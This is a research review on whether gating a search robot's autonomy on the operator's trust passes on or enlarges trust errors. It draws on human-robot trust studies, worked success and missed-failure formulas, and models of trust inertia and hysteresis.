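Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes in capability. Lee and See's definition includes changes in the robot's surroundings, so trust may need adjusting before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the robot crosses flat floors with a capability of 0.9 in clear air but 0.3 in smoke, and smoke fills the corridor for ten minutes of an hour's mission. The robot's average capability over the hour is 0.8. If the operator's trust stays at 0.8, a proportional gate gives the robot 0.5 too much autonomy during the smoke and 0.1 too little for the other fifty minutes. The robot performs a single function throughout, so asking the operator about each function separately would not help.

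### What operators' trust follows

The severity of these defects depends on what changes people's trust in practice. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied this with a real robot on a slalom course. Participants had to finish quickly, pass each gate on the correct side and do other tasks along the way. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot guarded against collisions. The researchers programmed the robot to sometimes turn the wrong way early, midway or late in the run.

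Drops in reliability affected trust, as well as when and how often people switched modes. But in a regression analysis by Desai and colleagues, trust was more strongly related to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. A gate based on the operator's felt trust could therefore change the robot's autonomy because of how the operator had been driving.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed data from the same experiment. After each wrong turn, participants heard a warning that gave the number of wrong turns so far. Among those who switched modes because of a warning, people who had heard more warnings before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot separate its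 failures from their own and settle for whichever mode is easier. A controller that used time in autonomous mode to measure trust could have badly overestimated these people's trust. Mode switches were also a poor measure, since only 39 of 400 followed a warning.

*Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) describes a smaller experiment in which 12 people steered a robot through mazes taped on the floor while a screen on the robot suggested the route. One participant, concentrating on the driving, went the wrong way and blamed the robot, giving it low trust ratings for misdirection although it was recommending the most efficient route. Other participants trusted the robot too much. In one of the two orders the researchers used, all but one person followed it into a dead end. Average trust fell during the runs with bad advice but stayed at or above the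 middle of the scale, and the sample was too small for the fall to be significant.

Trust can also change when the robot's competence does not. Reducing operators' situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around the robot, increased their trust, according to the slalom study team's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Losing the video feed doesn't make the robot any more likely to manage the stairs, but it may stop the operator from seeing the robot struggle.

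Trust can also depend on the robot's manner. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68% of the people who worked with an attentive robot of low competence reported high trust in it, compared with 30% when the robot was just as incompetent but inattentive. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that after a robot failed to grasp an object, people trusted it more if it showed at least some awareness of the failure. That awareness could be a fair sign of competence if it helped the robot recover. Otherwise, a proportional gate would give a robot extra autonomy because of its manner, even though it was no more capable.

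### Does distrust spread from one function to another?

Some of the older evidence is more favourable to trust gates. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or by hand. One subsystem occasionally failed while the others worked perfectly. People lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the others. Operators can therefore trust some functions of a system more than others, and a gate with a separate trust value for each function could use this.

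In another simulated plant, Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. The spread between functions matters more for the search robot, because driving on the flat and climbing stairs are functions of one machine, with the same body and probably the same cameras. An operator who has watched the robot fall on a staircase may well trust it less in a corridor.

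Later experiments found that distrust spread even between independent aids. According to the theory of system-wide trust, which *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* builds on, operators treat several aids as one entity, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in those near it. Lopez and colleagues review several studies with this result, mostly in simulated aviation and drone tasks. In one of these, from 2018, one poor drone lowered people's trust in three others, even though all four differed in colour, size and wing shape.

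In their own smart-home experiment, the number of voices in the interface affected whether students kept trusting the reliable controllers when another began to fail. After the perfect first block, the living-room controller became only 60% reliable, while the other three stayed perfect. Half the students heard one voice for all four rooms, and the other half heard a different voice for each room. Average trust in the living-room controller fell to between 20 and 25 in both groups. Average trust in the other controllers stayed at a little over 40 with four voices, but rose from about 46 to about 65 with one voice, even though a loss of trust in one part of a system usually spreads to the others.

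Lopez and colleagues interpret that rise as system-wide trust, because opinions of three unchanged controllers changed when a fourth one failed. They also consider that the students may have been becoming better calibrated to three perfect controllers. Either way, a gate that set autonomy in proportion to these ratings would have given the dining-room controller 0.63 for one group and 0.41 for the other, a difference due to the voices alone. When the students chose for themselves, the number of voices had no significant effect on which rooms they automated.

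The results may conflict because the studies differed in workload and duration. Lopez and colleagues point out that experiments finding system-wide trust often put people under time pressure or gave them several tasks at once. They also note that only three studies, including Lee and Moray's, ran over several days, and that these were among the few to find component-specific trust. A trained search operator has the experience that favours component-specific trust, but in a collapsed building she also has the kind of workload that seems to make it less likely.

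AI models, like people, can extend their distrust of one component to others. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much AI models checked the work of other components in a shared system. After one component failed, some models began re-checking components that had never failed. The samples were small, with ten disrupted runs and five smooth ones.

### Average trust and trust case by case

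Trust can match a system's capability on average and still have poor resolution, as a recent study outside robotics shows. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that classified skin lesions. Each person rated every prediction in one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others. Trust averaged 0.70, which was not significantly different from the accuracy people had experienced.

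But the set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in people's trust, compared with about 31% of the variation in the distance between their trust and measures of the system's performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. The same pattern would also appear if trust had barely changed while performance varied from set to set, which would mean poor resolution. The researchers acknowledge that the match between average trust and accuracy may be due to chance.

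Averaging also hides opposite errors in the results from *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracks trust calibration while people use AI tools. Over 144 recorded steps, people overtrusted the AI on 55, undertrusted it on 48 and were well calibrated on 41. In the financial scenario, overtrust outnumbered undertrust by 26 steps to 11, while in the legal scenario undertrust led by 23 to 9. Every session began in undertrust by design, which inflates the undertrust counts but cannot explain why the two scenarios went in opposite directions.

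Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) have designed a more direct test of resolution in *Quantifying Calibration*. About 100 people will sort shapes on a conveyor belt with an automated partner called Otto, which can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round. They will choose how much of the work to give Otto and rate their trust every 20 pieces. With perfect resolution, average trust would be 60 percentage points higher in the 80% rounds than in the 20% rounds.

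A trust gate needs this kind of evidence because it sets the robot's autonomy for the current task. Showing that operators' average trust equals the robot's average success rate is not enough. The operator in the stairs example would pass that test, but the gate would still give her robot nearly twice the autonomy it should have on the stairs.

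## Does a trust gate enlarge errors of trust or only pass them on?

Giving a robot too much autonomy on the stairs does harm only if the operator would have steered it up them more successfully. The harm from a wrong level of trust therefore depends on how the gate adjusts autonomy in response to that trust and on who would otherwise have controlled the robot.

A trust gate passes an error on if the loss is proportional to the error, so that doubling the overtrust doubles the loss. It enlarges the error if the loss grows faster than that. In a second sense, it also enlarges the error if the same mistaken trust would have led to a smaller loss under some other way of setting the autonomy level, so the answer in this sense depends on which alternative the gate is compared with.

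### What a wrong level of trust costs

Suppose a mission consists of many similar steps. The robot does a share *a* of them and succeeds at each with probability *c*. The operator does the rest by hand and succeeds at each with probability *h*. The expected share of successful steps is then:

success = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Under a proportional gate, *a* equals *T*. With correct trust, *T* would equal *c*. Subtracting the second case from the first gives the effect of an error:

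change in success = (*T* − *c*) × (*c* − *h*)

The first bracket is the error of trust, and the second is the robot's advantage over the operator.

In a cluttered room, the search robot might succeed at 60% of steps and the operator at 80%. If her trust is 0.9, the team succeeds at 62% of steps, compared with 68% if her trust were correct. In a clear corridor, the robot might succeed at 95% of steps and the operator still at 80%. If her trust is only 0.3, the team succeeds at 84.5% of steps instead of 94.25%.

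In both cases the loss is smaller than the error of trust. An error of 0.3 lowers success by 0.06, and an error of 0.65 lowers it by about 0.10. The loss also grows linearly with the error, so in this calculation a proportional gate passes errors on without enlarging them.

A threshold gate, by contrast, enlarges small errors close to the threshold and isn't affected by errors that don't move trust across it. With a threshold of 0.7, an operator in the cluttered room whose trust is 0.69 does everything herself, and the team succeeds at 80 steps in 100. If her trust is 0.71, the robot does everything and the team succeeds at 60. A difference of 0.02 in trust lowers the team's success by 20 steps in 100, but any further overtrust lowers it no further.

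The formula also complicates the argument against trust gates, because it implies that overtrust does no harm where the robot is better than the operator. If a delayed video link cuts the operator's success rate in the cluttered room to 40%, a trust of 0.9 gives the team 58 successes in 100, while a correct trust of 0.6 gives it only 52.

The other is that even correct trust is the wrong signal. In the original cluttered room, the best policy is for the operator to do every step, which yields 80 successes in 100. A gate that uses correct trust yields 68, which is 12 fewer even with no misjudgment of the robot. The operator's overtrust reduces successes by another 6.

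Trust becomes a useful signal only when the controller compares it with the operator's own ability, much as Saeidi and Wang's scheme compares trust with self-confidence. An error of trust then matters only if it changes which of the two is higher. If the operator correctly rates her own ability at 0.8, a trust of 0.75 is too high for the cluttered room but still leaves her in control, while a trust of 0.9 gives the robot control of every step.

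All of this assumes that the steps matter equally and that the operator and robot don't check each other's work. The second assumption is less realistic, because an operator who has handed over the driving usually still has the video feed and can stop the robot if she sees it going wrong.

### Missed failures

Suppose that the more the operator trusts the robot, the less closely she watches it, so that her chance of missing any given failure is *k* × *T*, where *k* is a constant. Then:

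missed failures per step = *a* × (1 − *c*) × *k* × *T*

The robot attempts a share *a* of the steps and fails at a fraction 1 − *c* of those, and the operator misses a fraction *kT* of the failures. If autonomy is fixed, missed failures grow in proportion to trust. Under a proportional gate, *a* equals *T*, so missed failures grow with the square of trust. More trust then gives the robot more chances to fail and makes the operator more likely to miss each failure.

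For a robot with a capability of 0.8, and a *k* of 0.8, the formula gives these numbers of missed failures per 100 steps.

| Operator's trust (*T*) | Autonomy fixed at 0.5 | Proportional gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 13.0 |

Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies missed failures by 1.8 when autonomy is fixed and by 3.24 with the trust gate. These figures are illustrative and are based on an invented value for *k* and an assumed straight-line relationship between trust and inattention.

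It also overstates the effect of error alone. The robot's capability is 0.8, so most of that rise in trust corrects distrust, and overtrust begins only above 0.8. Raising trust from 0.8 to 0.9 increases missed failures by 12.5% at any fixed level of autonomy and by about 27% under the gate, so the gate roughly doubles the percentage increase for small amounts of overtrust. This is enlargement in both senses, because the loss grows faster than the error and is larger than it would have been without the gate.

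Missed failures also change the earlier calculation. In the cluttered room, the robot succeeds at 60% of steps and the operator at 80%. If she does the step herself whenever she notices a failure, and *k* is still 0.8, the team succeeds at 78.0 steps in 100 when her trust is correct. If her trust rises to 0.9 while the autonomy level stays at 0.6, she watches less and the team's success falls to 73.4. If the gate also raises the autonomy level to 0.9, success falls to 70.1. Her mistaken trust therefore lowers success by 4.6 steps in 100 without the gate and by 7.9 with it.

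An operator who trusts the robot too little misses fewer of its failures, and the gate further reduces the number she misses by giving the robot less to do. Inattention can therefore make misuse worse, but it cannot explain why a gate would increase disuse. The explanation for disuse has to be what the operator fails to learn over time because she rarely sees the robot work by itself.

### Do people watch a trusted machine less?

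The square in the formula comes from the assumption that trust reduces monitoring. Several experiments support this, though mostly with small numbers of people.

Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation in a simulated plant, the less they monitored it. Lee (1992) found the same in a simulated pasteurisation plant, in the fourth experiment of his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators there checked on automation more often if they did not trust it. According to *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, drivers of automated vehicles who reported more trust watched the road less and paid more attention to another task.

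Whether operators look less at a robot they trust may depend on the type of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments that recorded where people looked. People looked at the automated task less often when they had more trust in the automation's performance, meaning what it does and how reliably. There was no such relationship for trust in its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). An operator who trusts a robot because it has successfully crossed ten rooms has performance-based trust, the kind associated with looking less.

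The correlation between trust and monitoring is not strong. For a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected published correlations between the two, which averaged only −0.14. One of the studies had measured something rather different, how often people called up extra information before accepting the automation's suggestion. Without that study, the average was −0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in monitoring. That average rests on just three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from six people in Muir and Moray's work.

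A correlation also doesn't show whether trust or inattention came first. Trust may lead people to look away, but people who look away also see fewer faults, so they may come to trust the machine more. In the slalom experiments, operators who knew less about what was happening around the robot trusted it more, which suggests the second explanation. If inattention causes trust, a gate would still give the most autonomy to the robots that operators watch least, but raising an operator's trust would not necessarily make her watch less.

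An operator who looks less often may also still catch failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured missed failures directly. Forty people used a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant at a high or a low level for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching what it missed than those with the switching one.

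Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to complacency, but they varied the consistency of the automation, not people's trust in it. More relevant to the search robot, they also found that people who had nothing to do except monitor caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So *k* may be close to zero for an operator who can give the robot her full attention, and well above zero for one who is also talking to a medic and watching a second robot. This is a problem for trust gates, because one of the main reasons for giving a robot autonomy is to free its operator for other work.

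A related experiment seems to contradict the idea that trusting people miss more automation failures. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and colleagues (1993) gave 24 non-pilots the same kinds of task and a questionnaire that rates how prone someone is to complacency about automation. Lee and See report that when reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. They connect this with research on trust between people, which found that generally more trusting people are no more gullible than others and are better at predicting who deserves trust.

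The result is still compatible with the idea that complacency reduces vigilance. Among the high scorers, those with higher complacency scores tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42). The questionnaire measures a general attitude to automation, and someone with a favourable attitude may still have little trust in a particular machine. Both comparisons were also small, since the experiment had only 24 participants. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that trusting people are careless, but it doesn't show what happens when one person's trust in one robot rises too high.

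If trust affects monitoring only weakly, missed failures under the gate grow more nearly in proportion to trust than to its square. Suppose that raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of missing a failure only from 50% to 58%. Missed failures then rise by a factor of 1.16 at fixed autonomy and about 2.1 under the gate. Most of the increase under the gate occurs because the robot attempts a share of steps 1.8 times as large. This larger share would add missed failures even if trust had no effect on attention, but its contribution is no more than proportional to trust.

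### Following a robot that has failed

People can miss a robot's failure even while watching it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people online for one simulated evacuation and 129 for another. Participants had to leave a virtual office building quickly, either to earn a bonus or to survive, and could choose to have a robot guide them. They then did the same in a second maze. The robot either went directly to the exit, took a long route, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped.

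Before their main experiments, Robinette and colleagues tried other kinds of robot failure. One robot searched the whole building except for the place where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another nearly reached the exit but kept driving into a wall, and participants did not understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these versions, partly because participants took so long to realise that anything was wrong.

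In the main experiments, where the failures were easier to recognise, bad guidance reduced self-reported trust by 53%. Reporting trust in the robot correlated strongly (0.745) with choosing to use it. People kept following the robot when its failure looked like ordinary searching, but many stopped trusting it once it had clearly failed, so the experiments don't show that people will follow any faulty robot. A trust gate would likewise respond sooner to a robot that stops in a corner than to one that keeps searching the wrong rooms.

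Robinette and colleagues regard the difference between evacuees and operators as significant. An evacuee has no control over the robot and can only choose between its directions and their own intuition, often without having seen such a robot before. The search operator has a map, a joypad and some training, so she should recognise a pointless search sooner. She also isn't following the robot through the building, so she can look at something else while it goes round again.

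### What operators do when they choose for themselves

A defender of trust gates can reply that operators act on their trust anyway. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use, and operators rejected automation they distrusted and did the job by hand. An operator who trusts the search robot too much will probably leave it in charge on the stairs with or without a gate. On this view, a gate enlarges errors only compared with an arrangement that responds less to trust, such as a fixed level of autonomy, and that has its own problems.

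The objection is correct about the comparison. How much it weakens the case against gates depends on how closely people's reliance follows their trust when they are free to choose. The evidence on this is mixed.

In her review, Patton found an average correlation of only 0.15 between trust and dependence on automation (using it or following its advice), so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average correlation and concluded that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

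These correlations compare different people. One operator may rate her trust more generously than another, even though each hands over more work as her own trust rises. Lee's thesis followed individual operators over time and found a much closer relationship. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. This does not mean that trust alone would have predicted their choices nearly as well.

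The other side can therefore reply that a trust gate removes every factor except trust from the choice of autonomy level. In a made-up example, an operator in the cluttered room has a trust of 0.9. When she sets the level herself, she gives trust the same weight as all other factors combined, so only half of any error in her trust affects the level. If she is confident in her driving and uneasy about the rubble, the other factors might favour a level of 0.3. She then chooses 0.6, and by the first formula the team succeeds at 68 steps in 100, compared with 62 under the gate.

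Some of the influences that the gate removes contain information that the controller needs:

- Self-confidence is the operator's estimate of *h*, her own chance of success. A gate that uses only trust has no other source for it.
- Workload affects how well she can drive at that moment and how closely she can watch the robot.
- Her sense of risk reflects the cost of a failure, which the success formula leaves out altogether.
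- Second thoughts give her a chance to notice, with her hand already on the joypad, that the room ahead is not like the last one.

They can also be wrong. Patton cites research showing that people are often overconfident in their own abilities, especially at difficult tasks, and that operators' self-confidence is not an accurate guide to their competence. Workload can lead people to use automation when they have no good reason to. If the operator in the example is so busy that everything else favours a level of 1, she chooses 0.95, and the team succeeds at 61 steps in 100, slightly fewer than under the gate. Parasuraman and Riley note that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. A designer might prefer a gate for that reason alone, since its behaviour is predictable once its input is known.

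When a gate infers trust from the operator's behaviour instead of using her rating, it accidentally lets in some influences other than trust. If she takes the joypad because she is nervous, the gate lowers the autonomy level, which is the right response even though the inference of low trust is wrong. If she falls silent because she is busy, the gate may raise the level just as she has stopped watching.

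A recent experiment shows how strong these other influences can be. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Neither their general inclination to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it.

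The aviators' choices did depend on the task. They handed over resource management without a prompt on 59 of 68 possible occasions and target tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. A gate based on their trust ratings would have divided the work quite differently. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trust gate merely automates what operators would do anyway.

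The result does not clearly favor operator choice, though. The aviators used the automation about as much in trials where it was 70% reliable as in trials where it was 90% reliable, so its capability wasn't guiding their decisions. They also scored higher the more they used it, so some of them were probably doing tasks by hand that they should have left to the automation.

Operators' trust may follow a robot's capability more closely than their dependence on it does. In experiments that varied the reliability of automation, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If an operator trusts a robot more because it has become more reliable, a gate could therefore correct her reluctance to use it. But the gate would respond just as strongly if her trust had risen because the robot had apologised or because she had lost the video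 feed.

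## What happens when trust lags behind a robot's failures?

A robot's capability can change from one task to the next, but an operator's trust usually takes longer to change, so trust that was appropriate at the start of a mission can be wrong ten minutes later. Researchers call this lag trust inertia. A trust gate makes the robot's autonomy level lag too, so the level suits the robot's earlier capability until the operator's trust catches up.

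### The first measurements

Lee and Moray measured trust inertia in their simulated pasteurisation plant, which had three subsystems, two pumps and a heater. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. A faulty pump delivered more or less than its setting, typically by 15% to 35%, so a pump set to 14 might deliver 9 or 19.

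Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after a fault, but it did not depend on the latest trial alone. Lee found that the effects of both passing and continuing faults spread over several trials. He and Moray expressed this in an equation, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for US Air Force pilots:

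trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

Fault is a code from 0 (none) to 4 (an error of 35%), and performance is a percentage of the best possible. The inertia comes from the 0.570, which means that 57% of any gap between trust and its eventual level remains after one trial, about a third after two, and about a tenth after four. Including trials further back did not improve the equation's fit.

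Engineers call this a first-order response. The change at each step is proportional to the remaining gap, so trust moves quickly at first and then more slowly, like a hot drink cooling to room temperature. The time constant is the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap, a little under two trials here. A longer time constant means lower temporal specificity.

Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the machine works as well as before, from chronic ones, which leave it permanently worse. According to the equation, if performance stays the same, the largest fault lowers trust by 3.0 points on the trial where it occurs. If the pump then works properly again, trust is only 0.5 points below its original level on the next trial. If the fault continues, the loss grows to 3.5 points on the next trial and eventually to 4.1. So about 70% of the full loss comes on the first trial, and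 inertia delays only the rest.

According to Lee and See, a chronic failure lowers trust until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A trust gate could undo that workaround. Suppose the search robot starts pulling left on stairs, and the operator learns to correct for it with the joypad. If her trust recovers because the robot climbs well with her corrections, the gate gives the robot more control of the steering and leaves her less able to correct it.

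Inertia also affects operators' own choices about using automation. In Lee's thesis, the model that accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in automation use was also a time-series model, and he replicated the result with different faults. This suggests that an operator without a trust gate would also respond late to a decline.

### What the delay costs

A simple first-order model shows how the delay affects autonomy:

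new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (capability − old trust)

Suppose the search robot's capability suddenly falls from 0.95 to 0.50, perhaps because a wheel has come loose. After each task, the operator's trust closes a tenth of the gap between it and the robot's capability. As before, the correct autonomy level equals capability, and a proportional gate sets autonomy equal to trust.

| Tasks since the decline | Trust and autonomy | Excess autonomy |
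|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 21 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The gate takes about 21 tasks to come within 0.05 of the right level. In total, the robot in effect does 4.5 tasks that it should have left to the operator, which is the initial gap divided by the fraction closed at each task (0.45 ÷ 0.1). If she would succeed at 80% of them by hand and the robot succeeds at 50%, the team loses 1.35 successes to the delay. A threshold gate set at 0.7 leaves the robot fully in charge for eight tasks after the decline, which loses 2.4 successes, and then returns everything to the operator.

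The assumed rate, a tenth of the gap per task, is slow compared with the rate in the pasteurisation plant. At Lee and Moray's rate of 43% per trial, trust would come within 0.05 of capability after four tasks, and the total excess would be only about one task. But a trial in the plant is not equivalent to one of the robot's tasks. Raeth and Reising mention Victor Riley's observation that the plant simulation ran much more slowly than a military flight. The gap might close by less per task when tasks follow each other within seconds.

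So far the gate only passes on the operator's delay. If the gate has to estimate her trust, a slow estimate adds to that delay. Suppose the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward her actual trust at each task. This adds 0.45 ÷ 0.2 = 2.25 tasks' worth of excess autonomy, for a total of 6.75. A capability gate that averages past performance also lags, but it doesn't have to wait for the operator to change her mind.

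### Measuring trust while the robot is failing

Researchers often ask people about their trust only after a run has ended, when some of the changes have faded and what happened first or last may have too much influence on the answer. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run, using a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. They found that trust had inertia and that ratings at the end of a run hid the trust people had lost after early drops in reliability. An engineer who fitted a trust model to such ratings could wrongly conclude that early failures hardly matter.

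In the same experiment, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people shared control with the robot, independently of their trust. An operator who sees that the robot has low confidence in its position can take over without first losing trust in it. A gate that uses only her trust would not respond to that warning.

The timing of a failure may affect how long people take to react. Kaniarasu and colleagues reanalysed the earlier slalom experiment, looking at mode switches that followed a warning about a wrong turn. They concluded that people took longer to recognise a drop in reliability when it came near the start, but only 11 of these switches came from runs with an early drop, so this is not strong evidence. However, they also cite another analysis by the team, in which people took twice as long to switch out of autonomy after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early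 one.

Yang and colleagues measured trust after each success or failure. Seventy-five people looked at a series of pictures, then picked the one they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. They answered once on their own and again after a recommendation from an automated aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, depending on the participant's own answers, so it took about three successes to make up for one failure.

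These steps are small enough to cause a long delay. Suppose an operator's trust rises by 1.6 points after each success and falls by 4.3 after each failure, and the robot starts failing half its tasks. Her trust then falls by an average of 1.35 points per task and takes about 15 tasks to drop from 90 to 70. Yang and colleagues did not test an aid that unreliable, and people may react differently to a robot than to advice about pictures.

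The final outcome also influenced trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when a participant abandoned a correct answer because of it, but by 3.7 points when the participant ignored it and got the answer right. An operator who keeps stopping the robot just before it hits something may therefore lose less trust in it than one who lets it crash. The gate would then leave the robot with more autonomy because the operator is good at preventing collisions.

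### Obvious failures and hidden ones

Trust sometimes changes faster. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the remaining bricks in another. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Average trust changed as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100.

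| Task | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

A single failure lowered trust by about 20 points, roughly four to five times as much as in the picture test. One possible reason is that the robot's failures were rare and left participants without the brick or number they needed. People in the picture test knew the aid was imperfect and saw it fail repeatedly.

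After the apology, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Everyone saw the apology, so the study doesn't show how much trust they would have regained without it. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence. A threshold gate set at 0.6 and using these averages would have ended the robot's autonomy after each failure and restored it after each apology, before the robot had done anything to show it could now succeed.

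*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* also found a quick drop in trust. Fifty-four people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during every second puzzle. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 to 5.69 after the first failure, then changed little after the next two. According to the abstract, people's opinions fell less when the robot repeated the same kind of failure than when it failed in different ways. But that difference was significant only for how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure, not for trust (p = 0.36). The robot failed on three of its 24 puzzle pieces, so a modest loss of trust that soon stopped may have been about right.

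Evacuation experiments with guide robots provide similar evidence. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, report a significant loss of trust after a single failure. However, they asked people whether or not they had trusted the robot, and a yes-or-no question cannot detect a gradual change. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which trust in an automatic pump controller dropped quickly when its performance declined.

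All of this evidence concerns failures that people could see, but people do not always recognise what they see as a failure. In the betting experiment by Violette and colleagues, 326 people watched a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Bets were scored from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The average score fell by 3.40 when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 when it froze for 15 seconds. But when it smoothly put a reusable thermos in the bin and left the bottle on the table, the score rose by 0.19, and 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. The overall evidence for a difference between types of failure was weak after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068).

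The search robot could make a similar mistake by thoroughly searching the wrong room. A gate would probably lower its autonomy more for freezing in a doorway, although searching the wrong room might delay a victim's rescue more. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers kept trusting the navigation display for more than a day after the antenna cable came apart. Inertia alone doesn't explain such a long delay, since the officers saw little on the display to change their minds.

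A gradual decline can also escape notice. Suppose dust collects on the search robot's camera and its capability falls by 0.01 with each task. If the operator's trust closes a tenth of the gap between trust and capability each time, it settles at 0.10 above capability for as long as the decline continues. This assumes that she can perceive the decline. If no task goes much worse than the one before, she may not notice anything until the robot collides with a wall.

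### Too much autonomy, then too little

Trust also lags after a repair, so a repaired robot gets too little autonomy at first. Suppose that, in the worked example, a technician fixes the loose wheel after 21 tasks and capability returns to 0.95. The operator's trust is then 0.55, and it climbs back as slowly as it fell. The shortfall in autonomy totals 4.0 tasks' worth, which equals the excess over the previous 21 tasks. Average autonomy over the whole episode is therefore correct, even though the robot had too much while it was faulty and too little after the repair.

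The shortage is greater if trust rises more slowly than it falls. If the operator's trust closes only a thirtieth of the gap per task after the repair, the shortage comes to 12 tasks' worth. Lee and See use the term hysteresis for a delayed response that depends on the direction of change. The slalom experiment by Desai and colleagues showed something similar. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* reports that participants waited longer to return to autonomy after reliability improved than they had taken to leave it. Riley expected the same of pilots who can do a job by hand, because for them a failure of the automation matters more than its recovery.

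Trust recovered much faster in the betting experiment. After a failure and two successes, people rated the robot as more reliable than they had at the start, though slightly less reliable than did people who had seen it succeed in every video. Watching videos is easier than handing over control of a real robot, which may explain part of the difference. A quick recovery can also be a mistake, because a robot that succeeds only half the time has a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

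A gate can also give the robot too little autonomy when the robot's capability hasn't changed. A robot with a capability of 0.95 fails at one task in twenty by chance. If a striking failure lowers the operator's trust from 0.95 to 0.75, a proportional gate cuts the robot's autonomy by 0.20. When trust changes faster, the gate responds sooner to a real decline in capability, but the robot's autonomy also depends more on chance.

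### Can the delay make autonomy swing back and forth?

Lee and See remark that poor temporal specificity acts as a time delay, which makes reliance unstable and trust more volatile. A first-order lag alone does not have this effect. In the worked example, trust falls from 0.95 towards 0.50 without passing it, so autonomy decreases steadily and settles. Autonomy can swing back and forth only if it also affects trust and there is a further delay, such as a lag in the controller's estimate of trust.

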